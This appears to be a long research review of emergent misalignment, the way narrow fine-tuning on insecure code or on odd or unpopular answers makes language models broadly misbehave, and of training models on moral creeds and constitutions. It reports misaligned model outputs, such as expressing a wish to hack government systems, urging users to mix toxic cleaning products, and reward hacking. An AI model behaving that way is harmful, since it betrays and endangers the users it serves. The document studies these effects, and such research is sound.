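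Training on insecure code made a base model much worse, even though it had no assistant training to lose. The same flawed code had a much larger effect when the labels attributed it to a character whose role is to help. Pretraining alone seems to be enough for a model to treat a treacherous assistant as a different sort of character from a careless user. These tests put their questions in a format similar to the training data, because base models otherwise tend to reply with more code. The rates are therefore not comparable with those for GPT-4o.

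The post acknowledges that its hypothesis doesn't fit everything. Training on secure code also made models less coherent but did not misalign them, and the hypothesis does not explain the evil numbers. A researcher on the original study replied that the useful test would be whether the insecure-code model sounds more human than the secure-code and class copies. The post had compared it only with the original GPT-4o.

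The objection is still partly right. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so inhibitions do limit the effect under that kind of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that after training on insecure code, alignment fell more in models that started out better aligned (initial alignment and the change correlated at −0.60). That would fit a loss of something the models had gained in training, although a well-behaved model also has more room to get worse.

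The effects also vary across questions, depending partly on what the model was like before the training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 320 questions about harmful matters and 1,414 everyday ones. The model's internal response to a question before the harmful training predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in scores afterwards. Scores after training also correlated with those of the pretrained model, at about 0.3 on average. So the training brings out some existing tendencies, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and different training sets produce different patterns.

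The same study compared fine-tuning on the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers to the same prompts, taken from a website where chemists answer each other's questions. Both sets caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted set caused more. Without the upvoted set, the whole effect would have looked like the result of bad answers. Human answers that a community considers good evidently aren't always a neutral control for a model that has learned an assistant's manner.

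Even if the models have done more than lose their inhibitions, they may not have acquired bad values. Betley and colleagues are reluctant to ascribe goals to them. Telling the models that they would gain or lose points made no important difference, and the harmful answers don't seem to serve any aim. The same model may answer the same question helpfully one time and abusively another. This behaviour is better described as a character the model sometimes adopts than as a settled preference for harm.

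### The link and the value

Training on code changed the models' answers about politics and money, which neither lookup alone nor a narrow rule about programming can explain. The class control and the matched wrong-advice sets show that the change depends on the moral meaning of the trained behaviour, that is, whether the assistant is betraying, misleading or serving the person who asked. The models must therefore have some way of grouping acts that look nothing alike, such as leaving a security hole and recommending fraud.

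Nobody had trained the base models to be honest or to protect users, yet a few thousand examples of treachery were enough to turn them into malicious assistants. The same collapse in GPT-4o therefore does not establish that it held the corresponding good value before training reversed it. A model can learn from novels, news and arguments that deceit and cruelty go together without being disposed to avoid either. Inverted training reveals this grouping, but not why GPT-4o originally wrote safe code. It may have done so out of something like concern for the user, or because it had learned which answers go with requests for code. That depends on the grounded training, and either history is compatible with the collapse.

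## Training on harmless but odd or unpopular answers

Insecure code and wrong advice harm the user, so training on them cannot show whether harmless answers would affect a model's behavior as broadly. The closest tests of an arbitrary rule are a few experiments that trained models on answers that were harmless, and often correct, but odd. Most of these experiments are posts on the forum LessWrong. Individuals did most of the work, usually with small samples and in one case in a single afternoon, and it was not peer reviewed, so the exact rates deserve little trust. Still, several of the harmless datasets made models misbehave, and others changed them in quite different ways.

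### Unpopular tastes

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, began with models already misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). When asked about their tastes, these models stated preferences more readily than ordinary models did and tended to like art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike.

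Woodruff then tested whether the link also works in reverse. In the training set, a user asks an open-ended question about aesthetics and the assistant names something unpopular. The assistant harms and disobeys no one by doing this, since a question about favourite music has no wrong answer. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the questions from the insecure-code study 15.9 per cent of the time.

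As a control, training on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly, caused notably less misalignment than training on unpopular ones. Woodruff also made datasets with longer answers, in which the assistant explained its preference, and varied how strongly the assistant expressed it. Training on unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the answers were mild and long, so bluntness can't be the whole cause. The results were similar in Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model.

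Both of these rules are arbitrary, yet training on one affected answers on unrelated subjects much more than training on the other. The lack of an ethical reason for a rule evidently doesn't determine how much training on it affects other answers.

Woodruff selected unpopular tastes that misaligned models had shown and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more, so they were not a random sample of harmless oddities. Unpopular tastes chosen another way might cause less misalignment.

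It is also unclear whether the model became malicious or merely contrary. A commenter on Woodruff's post pointed out that the flat-Earth theory and making money from fake designer handbags are unpopular, just as accordion polka remixes are. A model that had learned always to give unpopular answers would therefore score as misaligned, although it would only be applying its arbitrary rule more widely. The commenter suggested testing cases where the popular answer is the worse one. "Follow your passion" is popular career advice, but Claude called it poor when asked for its unpopular opinions. A contrary model should keep criticising this advice, while a malicious one should start recommending it.

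### Correct answers in bad taste

Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, used an even sillier dataset of 200 answers, written by Claude, that are correct but mention excrement. For example, a farmer who wants better crops might spread manure, and a new cat owner should buy a litter box. Another instance of Claude checked the answers and found nothing harmful. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on this set and asked it the eight standard questions 200 times each. Most of its answers were harmless, but some expressed a desire to hack into government systems or encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas.

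Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code study, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself produce 1 to 2 per cent misalignment on these questions. He suggested a control with the same questions and ordinary answers. Bostock added this control, and the model trained on it gave fewer harmful answers than the one trained on the scatological set. Another commenter noted that the average harm score had hardly changed. The effect was therefore a few harmful answers among many normal ones, in one small model.

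Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both datasets more formally in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 unpopular aesthetic preferences and another on 200 scatological answers. For each copy, they sampled 150 answers to each of the eight questions and discarded the incoherent ones. Of the rest, 54 of 918 (5.88 per cent) were misaligned after training on the preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52 per cent) after training on the scatological answers. They don't describe a copy trained on ordinary answers, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the misalignment comes from fine-tuning itself.

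The choice of judge matters almost as much as the dataset. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge of the same aesthetic answers, the rate rose from 3.72 to 8.02 per cent. Just counting answers that scored exactly at the threshold raised the GPT-4o mini rate from 3.72 to 9.62 per cent. Woodruff's 15.9 per cent comes from a different model and set-up, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

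Training on profanity led to a different sort of misbehaviour. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, Llama-3.1-8B wrote about random Wikipedia topics, and another model added swear words without changing the facts. Two models filtered out rewrites that had become hostile or speculative, leaving about 2,000. The experimenter then trained one copy of Llama on these and another on the original answers.

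The copy trained on profanity acted like a person who swears a lot. When offered a wish, it asked for the complete FBI file on the Doors. It said that as ruler of the world it would introduce a global minimum wage and redistribute wealth. Some of its answers were nastier, such as a demand that the user track down a woman who had left it. But the experimenter found even the harmful answers more like an unpleasant person's behaviour than the cartoonish evil of models trained on insecure code.

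The automatic judge marked down harmless answers for swearing, and a new judge told to ignore profanity still did so to some extent. The experimenter therefore read the 75 worst-rated answers and appears to have classed 10 as clearly malicious and 2 as merely selfish, though the published count contains a misprint. The copy trained on clean answers gave no malicious ones. Training on profane answers therefore did cause some malice, but far less than the ratings indicated.

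### Mystics and Victorians

In a follow-up to Bostock's experiment, another forum member rewrote the answers in the language of non-dual spirituality, which denies any real division between the self and the world. The new answers describe a farmer spreading manure, for example, as consciousness fertilising itself. The questions, the references to excrement and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The resulting model gave far fewer harmful answers and no longer brought up hacking or cleaning products. Its answers scored high for harm only on the questions about making quick money and being tired of one's husband. When the forum member improved the style of the original answers without adding the spiritual language, the model still gave harmful answers.

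The model changed a great deal, though people might take this as a null result showing that odd training doesn't have to spread. As ruler of the world, it declared that all power is an illusion, and when offered a wish, it talked about the futility of wishing. A critic replied that it had learned to talk like a mystic, a much broader lesson than the one about excrement, and that the training answers gave no practical help to people with a cat or a field. Both points are fair. They also make the result more interesting, because the character that emerged was still mostly harmless even though the training answers were strange and unhelpful. However, a judge looking for harm may find little to object to in vague answers.

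The clearest case of harmless but odd answers changing a model's whole character involves outdated bird names. Betley and other researchers reported it in December 2025, in work on what they call weird generalization. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset. A user asks for the name of a bird, and the assistant gives one of 208 names, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk", that appear in Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) and have since gone out of use. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 adopted a broad 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in openly available models.

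*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that other datasets, including one of city names, led to different shifts, such as a pro-Israel slant. In their benchmark, Domingues and colleagues put the paper's datasets in a separate category, as related to emergent misalignment but possibly distinct from it.

Outdated bird names are harmless and aren't rude, but they belong to a particular period. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned to use them, it also began to answer unrelated questions as someone from that period might, although it could have learned only the narrow rule of using old names for birds. The persona account predicts this broader change when an arbitrary rule is typical of some sort of person.

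Clarke and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depends on the other training data. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, on 600 requests from a user called Michael, all answered with archaic bird names. At most 10 per cent of the models' later answers to Michael showed the 19th-century persona. When they added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with current bird names, the share for Michael rose to 71.9 per cent in Qwen and 77.3 per cent in Gemma. It stayed low for users with other names.

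The ordinary examples seem to have helped by showing the models that old names went with Michael and not with bird questions in general. An arbitrary rule that appears to have no wider effect may therefore have one in another training mixture, or on test questions that include the right cue. This makes a single null result weaker evidence of rule lookup.

### How far the training had to go

The comparison between odd and ordinary answers has a serious flaw, which Bostock noticed. Training reduces a quantity called loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. For an answer of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

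loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(correct token)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct token in turn. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 1 nat means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of e⁻¹, or 37 per cent.

The loss on Bostock's scatological answers started at about 6 nats, and the loss on the ordinary answers started at about 3. Training brought both down to about 1, a drop of about 5 nats for the model trained on the scatological answers and about 2 for the control. The two models therefore differed in how much they had to learn as well as in what they learned. The forum member who wrote the spiritual answers reported a starting loss of about 7.

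| Training answers | Starting loss (nats) | Typical probability of the correct token | Harmful answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 1 in 20 | Fewest |
| Scatological | about 6 | 1 in 400 | Rare, but clearly more than the control |
| Scatological and spiritual | about 7 | 1 in 1,100 | Fewer than with scatological answers alone |

The spiritual answers had the highest starting loss but did less damage than the plainer scatological ones. This is the best evidence in these posts that harm depends on the content of the answers as well as their starting loss, though it comes from one run on one small model.

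The other experiments probably have the same flaw. A model presumably assigns higher probability to popular tastes than to unpopular ones, so Woodruff's two sets may also have started at different losses. The imbalance is even larger in the profanity experiment, because Llama had written the clean answers itself and would have needed little change to reproduce them.

A better design would match the two sets' loss before training. Researchers could compute the untrained model's loss on many candidate answers and choose a control set whose loss starts as high as the odd set's but whose answers are not rude or disliked. For example, they could use correct answers that all mention limestone. Farmers can also spread crushed limestone on their fields, and few people would think less of an assistant that mentioned it. If the loss on this set also fell from 6 nats to 1, any remaining difference in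 harm would be much harder to attribute to the amount of training.

Models with matched losses may still have changed by different amounts, because a model can lower its loss a lot by learning one simple thing, such as to expect excrement in every answer. Researchers could therefore also save copies during training and compare those whose weights (the network's adjustable numbers) have moved equally far from the start. Bostock mentions a similar control from work on steering, in which researchers push a model's internal states in a chosen direction. They compare that push with a random one of the same size.

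### Why odd answers might misalign a model

One explanation, which applies the persona account to harmless data, is that unpopular or crude answers are evidence of a character who flouts norms. Someone who answers a question about pavements with "dog poo" is a little more likely than average to give an offensive answer to something else. A commenter on Bostock's post proposed a version specific to chatbots, in which the model learns during pretraining how assistants normally talk. Fine-tuning on examples that depart from this would then push it towards the nearest familiar alternative, the "evil ChatGPT" that people elicit with trick prompts.

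This explanation fits the variety of the results. Models trained on profanity acted like a foul-mouthed but mostly harmless man, those trained on spiritual language like a mystic, and those trained on old bird names like a Victorian. Each is roughly the sort of speaker who would have given the training answers. Some evidence also suggests that training on taste changes how a model describes itself. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, collected statements it made about itself, and fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 on those statements. The copies showed misalignment slightly more often than the model that made the statements. Statements from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. However, the researchers note that models can pass traits to copies of themselves through data that seems unrelated to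 those traits, so the content of the statements may not have caused the effect.

It is easy to find a character that fits a known result, so the explanation needs predictions made in advance. A commenter on Woodruff's post suggested several. If the model is responding to defiance, unpopular tastes should do less harm when they are expressed with embarrassment rather than pride, or when a user has asked for them with a question like "What do you enjoy that most people dislike?" On a forum for doom metal fans, praise of Taylor Swift should do more harm than praise of doom metal, because it would be the provocative answer there. These experiments would be inexpensive, and they would show whether the model had learned an odd character or a hostile one.

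Another explanation, which doesn't rely on characters, is that the model may represent "normal" and "aligned" behaviour in overlapping ways, so training it away from one also moves it away from the other. Another commenter on Bostock's post suggested this after noticing that the datasets known to misalign models (unpopular tastes, excrement and perhaps insecure code) looked unusual for an assistant, while the harmless controls looked typical. The commenter doubted that this was the main cause when the training data are openly malicious.

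In its simple form, this explanation predicts that more abnormal training will do more harm. The spiritual answers are evidence against that, and so are the bird names, which led to antiquated answers but, in these accounts, not malicious ones. A narrower version fits these results better. Perhaps the overlap is among all the things people disapprove of, such as ugly buildings, filth and cruelty, rather than between abnormality and misalignment. But this version makes nearly the same predictions as the norm-breaking character explanation, and none of the experiments on odd answers can distinguish the two.

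The remaining explanation is erosion, a more general form of the objection about lost inhibitions. A network that learns something new can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues argue that many claims about which data misalign models overlook simple settings such as the learning rate. There is good evidence that the amount of training matters, at least for insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models mastered the coding task before they became misaligned, and that a lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment in GPT-4o while preserving 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task.

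Other evidence counts against erosion as a full account. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that two standard ways of limiting changes to a network, LoRA and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), made little difference to how far unsafe personas spread beyond their training domain. Erosion also doesn't explain why one dataset produces a Victorian persona and another a mystic, since models that had only lost their safety training should behave more alike.

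In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They trained models on narrowly harmful data and measured how close each test question lay to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Answers to more distant questions were less evil, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance probably helps determine where the effects of training appear. But Woodruff's datasets of popular and unpopular tastes use the same sort of questions, and Bostock's two sets use identical ones, so the distance between training and test questions can't by itself explain why one set in each pair did more harm.

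The character account currently best explains the direction of these changes, and the amount of training probably affects their size. Gupta and colleagues, however, say they cannot use their own runs to distinguish between erosion, lost ability and a changed persona.

### The search for a neutral rule

All these training sets gave the language model a lot of information about the speaker, even though an ethicist would call them arbitrary or at most impolite. In the text the model learned from, people who praise ugly buildings, swear constantly or use bird names from 1838 also differ from other people in many other ways.

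Experimenters can't rely on intuition to tell which rules have such a meaning. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict what behaviour a dataset would cause. The 64 datasets came from an automated search for surprising side effects. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and a leading language model was right in 86 per cent. The search favoured data that look ordinary, so people may do better on typical datasets. Still, a control that seems neutral to its designer could easily have an effect.

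The rule about shops whose names begin with B, which looked safe earlier, has this problem too. A shop's initial means very little, but refusing to answer a customer's harmless question because of it is capricious, and an assistant trained to be helpful would hardly ever do so. The training would therefore start at a high loss and might suggest an obstructive character. A rule that keeps the answers equally helpful would be better, such as giving the shop's address before its opening hours when the name begins with B, and after them otherwise.

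Even that rule would need testing. Researchers could check its starting loss, ask several models what kind of speaker would follow it, and give the model trained on it the same open-ended questions as the others. A rule based on popular tastes might still be unsuitable, since it could suggest an agreeable, conventional character and make the model look better behaved than it was before. The comparison therefore has to include the model before fine-tuning. Training on several unrelated arbitrary rules would also help, because Woodruff's two sets show how much such rules can differ. If a grounded rule spreads further than a single arbitrary rule, the reason may only be that the arbitrary rule spreads unusually little.

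The existing experiments also rarely measure how far a model extends the odd rule itself. They test whether the training causes misbehaviour. Nobody seems to have checked, for example, whether a model trained to like unpopular music and buildings also comes to like unpopular food. Without such measurements, we can say that training on an arbitrary rule sometimes changes a model's character, but not whether the model generalises that rule as well as it would a grounded one.

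## Training on a moral outlook, real or invented

Training a model to give scatological answers or use old bird names can give it a new character, but neither implies duties the way a moral outlook does. If murder is wrong, for example, then helping a murderer is wrong too. A model trained to assert the first claim may or may not act on the second. A few researchers have taught models a set of moral beliefs and then tested behavior that no training example demonstrated.

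### Catholic beliefs without Catholic refusals

In the LessWrong post *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, 1a3orn (2025) asked whether a model trained to say that something is bad will then refuse to help with it. Murder would have been a poor test case because pretraining text includes many conversations in which chatbots decline to help with things like bombs or fraud. A model fine-tuned to chat may adopt the same habit whatever the fine-tuning examples contain, which 1a3orn calls leakage.

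The 2024 post *Base LLMs refuse too* found that three base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, before any chat training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that some base models often refuse harmful queries even after fine-tuning only on harmless mathematics transcripts. 1a3orn therefore chose a creed with prohibitions that ordinary chatbots don't enforce, and started from a base model so that a developer's earlier refusal training couldn't explain the result.

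The model was a Mistral base model with 12 billion parameters, and the training set had 6,000 exchanges of three kinds:

- 45 per cent were ordinary questions about subjects such as mathematics and geography, with ordinary answers.
- 45 per cent invited Catholic attitudes, with questions about baptism, abortion or why God created the world. Another model, playing a Catholic, wrote the answers and never declined to give one.
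- 10 per cent were refusals for reasons unconnected with morality. The assistant turned down gibberish, questions that needed live information, and a question about the capital of Venus. 1a3orn read through these refusals to check that none appealed to right and wrong.

1a3orn then gave the model about 40 requests contrary to Catholic teaching, such as one for help with an essay on how contraception has made the world better. The model refused 80 per cent of them, according to an automated judge. It refused only 8 per cent of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to Catholicism, so it had not become unhelpful in general.

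One of those few unrelated refusals was apt. The user wanted reasons why common arguments against Communism are false, and the model declined as "a Catholic AI". When writing the request, 1a3orn had forgotten that the Church teaches against Communism. The model may have been drawing on information about Catholics from pretraining, in which case the fine-tuning mainly determined whose beliefs it acted on. In another refusal, the model wrongly said that persuading a friend to give up online games would require deceiving him.

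The non-moral refusals mattered a great deal. When 1a3orn left them out and divided the training set equally between ordinary and Catholic answers, the model refused only about 17 per cent of the objectionable requests and deflected or half-answered another 17 per cent. 1a3orn's explanation is that someone who tries to answer every question, however garbled, is abnormally compliant, so a model imitating such a person is also unlikely to object on moral grounds. Because ordinary people sometimes say no, a few refusals of nonsense make the character more like one of them.

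The low figure probably understates how much the beliefs affected the answers. When asked for three reasons why abortion is good, this second model replied that abortion is not good, listed three reasons that "some pro-choice advocates" might give, and ended by condemning abortion again. The judge counted this as acceptance. Refusal isn't the only response that fits the beliefs, since a Catholic debating coach might have answered in much the same way.

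The refusals also followed a formula. In training, the assistant typically said that it couldn't comply and that obeying the command would require something it lacked, such as live information. In the tests, it used the same formula but said that obeying would require advocating a moral evil. The model seems to have learned the wording from one part of its training and when to use it from another, although no training example combined the two.

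1a3orn doesn't report training a copy on only the ordinary answers and non-moral refusals. Such a copy would presumably help write an essay praising contraception, as most chatbots do, but without that comparison we can't say exactly how many of the refusals are due to the Catholic answers.

### A religion of grass

A Catholic's refusals are easy to predict because the pretraining text must include many of them. 1a3orn therefore repeated the experiment with an invented religion, Gramenism. It holds that God is the Eternal Blade, whose life runs through all grasses, and that evil enters the world through monoculture. Gramenists don't eat single-grain bread, drink single-grain alcohol or habitually eat alone, and their ideal lawn resembles a prairie.

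The model had to learn all of this from fine-tuning. 1a3orn doubled the training set to about 12,000 exchanges in the same proportions, and varied the wording of the catechisms and the style of the answers so that the model would learn the doctrine rather than particular phrases. None of the Gramenist answers was a refusal, but the resulting model refused about 60 per cent of requests that went against Gramenist principles.

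The model didn't always get the principles right. When a user asked for a recipe for single-grain bread, which Gramenism forbids, the model supplied one and explained that such bread honours "the divine unity of one grain". The creed's commandment is "Unity in Diversity", and the model had apparently learned only the "Unity" part. If so, it misunderstood the doctrine but still acted in line with its understanding. 1a3orn expects larger models to refuse more often because they should learn the doctrine better. It's also possible that the model would have supplied the recipe anyway and just added religious language. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

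The published refusals are also weaker evidence than the rate suggests. Two of the three respond to users who wanted the model to call Gramenism dumb. A model could refuse these requests because they insult its own creed, without applying any of the creed's precepts. The third user wanted to plant a monoculture lawn, which the creed clearly condemns, but the model's stated reason for refusing was that helping would mean giving "harmful or misleading information". The creed is also less alien than it looks. Its God is a trinity, and ordinary environmental writing also objects to monoculture, so some of the inferences may have been familiar.

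Even so, neither the pretraining text nor the fine-tuning data showed a Gramenist refusing anything, yet the doctrine affected what the model would help with. Gramenist rules are arbitrary to an ethicist, although a believer has reasons for them within the creed. So a model can apply what it learned from assertions to actions it wasn't trained on, even when the ethics behind them is invented. This transfer is evidence that the model has learned more than a list of answers, but it doesn't show that the model has recognised anything morally important.

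A much larger experiment suggests that the belief needn't concern morality. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The researchers then tested the models on a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered one reply per belief for each question. On kinds of question absent from the training, such as how one copes or explains events, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Copies trained on the belief of being incapable also answered "I don't know" to factual questions that they could answer correctly, about three to six times as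 often as copies trained on the opposite belief.

This study has the control that 1a3orn's lacks. In three of the models, Wu and colleagues also trained copies on emotionally neutral replies to the same events, and the copies trained on a belief chose it more often than the neutral copies did in all 18 comparisons. The neutral replies themselves made "worthy" answers 14 to 24 points more common. Presenting the training sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam preserved 75 to 81 per cent of the spread. This suggests that in the Catholic data, both the answers that asserted doctrines as true and those that only reported what the Church teaches might have contributed.

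### Four constitutions, taught broadly and narrowly

Unlike 1a3orn, who taught beliefs and tested refusals, Del Pinal and colleagues taught refusals with reasons attached. They then tested whether the refusals spread to other kinds of harm and whether the model came to endorse the outlook behind the reasons. They call the first effect emergent alignment, a broad improvement in safe behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of good examples.

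They began with Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, and trained it only to be helpful. A far larger model then revised the smaller model's answers to harmful requests under one of four constitutions, each with ten articles. Under the consequentialist constitution, an act is right if it brings about the best outcome. The deontological one forbids certain acts whatever good they might do. The virtuous one makes the assistant's own rational excellence its ultimate good and has it evaluate every instruction. Under the subordinate one, which comes from Aristotle's account of the natural slave, the assistant accepts its users' authority, doesn't set its own ends, and finds its good in service.

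Under all four outlooks, the assistant refused when a user asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The consequentialist answer cited the lost trust and pain the plan would cause colleagues, the deontological one cited the co-worker's dignity, and the virtuous one cited the assistant's own honesty and integrity. The subordinate answer cited the plan's dishonesty and the damage it would do to the team's stability.

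For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues trained three copies on 1,000 examples each, half of them harmless requests with helpful answers. The other 500 covered all the usual kinds of harm for the broad copy, and only harassment or only illegal acts for the narrow copies. Two models screened the harassment requests for anything about chemical or biological weapons, and the illegal ones for misinformation, so that each narrow copy's training data would lack one kind of harm entirely. The researchers then tested each copy on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and sampled five answers to each. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automated judge classified as harmful.

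| Constitution | All requests, broad copy | All requests, harassment copy | All requests, illegal-acts copy | Chemical and biological requests, harassment copy | Misinformation requests, illegal-acts copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
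| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

Every narrow copy did far better than the helpful-only model, even on the kind of harm missing from the copy's training. If a model is trained only on refusals of harassment and then declines most requests about chemical weapons, it is plainly doing more than applying a rule about harassment.

The ranking of the constitutions changed with the breadth of the training. The virtuous copy was safest after broad training, but the consequentialist copy was safest after training on harassment. On misinformation, the three ethical constitutions were about equal after broad training, with harm rates between 3.0 and 5.2 per cent. After training only on illegal acts, the consequentialist copy did clearly worse than the other two. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how well an outlook generalises to new cases separately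 from how safe it makes a model on familiar ones.

That advice seems sound, but each condition had only one trained copy, so another run might rank them differently. The significance tests also treated five answers to the same request as five independent observations, which makes small gaps look more reliable than they are. One such gap is the consequentialist copy's 3.5-point lead over the virtuous one after harassment training.

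A larger problem is that HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. All the narrow copies had been trained on 500 refusals. The 500 helpful examples should have limited any general tendency to refuse, but Del Pinal and colleagues don't report testing the copies on harmless requests, as 1a3orn did. There is also no copy trained to refuse for an arbitrary reason, which would show how much of the improvement comes from training on refusals alone.

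### Obedience compared with the ethical outlooks

The subordinate constitution is the closest to a rule of obedience in these experiments, and copies trained on it gave the most harmful answers overall under all three kinds of training. The gap was widest for misinformation. Even after broad training, the subordinate copy gave harmful answers to 24.1 per cent of misinformation requests, about five times the highest rate among the ethical copies. The assistant described in the constitution obeys "lawful and reasoned commands", and much propaganda is lawful, so the subordinate copy may have had fewer grounds for refusing.

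It's less clear that obedience *spreads* badly. One way to check is to divide each narrow copy's improvement over the helpful-only model by the improvement of its broad counterpart:

share retained = (92.1 − narrow harm rate) / (92.1 − broad harm rate)

This ratio is 74 per cent (56.3 / 76.3) for the subordinate copy trained on harassment, against 80 to 87 per cent for the ethical constitutions. Among the copies trained on illegal acts, it is 95 per cent for the subordinate one and 93 to 95 per cent for the ethical ones. So the subordinate lesson carried over somewhat less well from harassment and just as well from illegal acts. Most of its disadvantage was already there after broad training.

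The subordinate copies also learned the behaviour they were trained on less well. After harassment training, the subordinate copy still gave harmful answers to 17.1 per cent of harassment requests, compared with 1.0 to 3.8 per cent for the ethical copies. The four training sets used the same requests, but a reviser working under an obedient constitution could have written fewer or softer refusals. If it did, the subordinate copies had less practice in refusing, and part of the difference is not due to how models generalise obedience.

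Training under the subordinate constitution on harassment alone removed 56 points of harm, compared with 69 to 74 for the ethical constitutions. The difference of 13 to 17 points doesn't isolate the effect of ethical reasons, because the subordinate constitution is a poor stand-in for a rule without reasons. It describes an outlook of service with a fair amount of ethics in it. It includes loyalty to human society, the sample answer about the co-worker objects to dishonesty, and the examples teach the assistant to disobey the user.

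### Which theory the models endorsed

To tell the four outlooks apart, Del Pinal and colleagues presented each copy with 360 statements of belief and had another model judge whether the copy agreed, disagreed or hedged. The table shows, as a percentage, how often each copy agreed with its own outlook.

| Copy and the outlook tested | Before safety training | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
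|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist, on utilitarianism | 61 | 82 | 84 | 75 |
| Deontological, on deontology | 63 | 63 | 96 | 94 |
| Virtuous, on virtue ethics | 93 | 90 | 95 | 91 |
| Subordinate, on deference to authority | 57 | 33 | 68 | 63 |

A copy might agree more with its own theory only because it agrees more with everything. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore calculated what they call constitutional voice, which is the change in agreement with a copy's own outlook minus the average change for the other three. For the broad consequentialist copy, agreement rose by 21 points on utilitarianism and fell by 50 on deontology, 21 on virtue ethics and 13.3 on deference:

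voice = 21 − (−50 − 21 − 13.3) / 3 = 49.1

The broad deontological copy had a voice of 20.4 entirely because it agreed less with the other outlooks, above all utilitarianism. It agreed with deontology exactly as often as before training. Averaged over the two narrow copies, the deontological voice rose to 37.5 and overtook the consequentialist voice, at 33.9, so here too the order depended on the breadth of the training. The virtuous copies had little voice because the model already agreed with 93 per cent of the virtue statements before training.

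These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that every constitution merely evokes the same generic good assistant. Still, the test is closer to the training than it looks. The deontological sample answer about the co-worker states that an action's rightness doesn't depend on its outcomes. A model trained on hundreds of answers like that has learned to state the doctrine as well as to refuse, and the questionnaire then tests whether it would say much the same thing. This is weaker evidence of transfer than the Gramenist refusals, where belief had to affect a different kind of act.

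The subordinate results are the hardest to interpret. The broad copy agreed with only a third of the statements about deference, but it openly disagreed with just 5 per cent and hedged on the rest. It also hedged on most of the statements about the other outlooks. It may have hedged because it was trained not to decide on ultimate ends, or it may just have become evasive. The narrow copies moved towards deference by 12 and 7 points, but those are only seven and four more agreements out of 60 statements. The copy trained on illegal acts moved further towards deontology and utilitarianism than towards deference.

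Some of the harassment-trained subordinate copy's agreement with other theories was really obedience. When shown a statement that certain duties must always be upheld, it agreed and explained that it was there to carry out the duties assigned to it. The judge recorded this as agreement with deontology. But when the consequentialist copy said that perfecting one's character was worthwhile because it led to good outcomes, the judge recorded no agreement with virtue ethics. The automated scoring is evidently inconsistent when a copy agrees with one theory for reasons that come from another.

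### Rewarding a theory's choices

*MoralReason* used rewards to teach ethical theories to Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model made large gains on unseen dilemmas, but the scoring method affects how to interpret them. Each dilemma had two options. In one, the reader can kill or spare a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Another model labelled which option utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics would each favour. The researchers kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

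During training, the model earned 3 points for choosing the target theory's option, lost 1 for choosing the other option, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that was typical of the theory, up to 2 points. At test time, the prompt didn't mention any theory.

The alignment score for a theory *f* is

score(*f*) = exp(*s*(*f*)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*g*)/τ)

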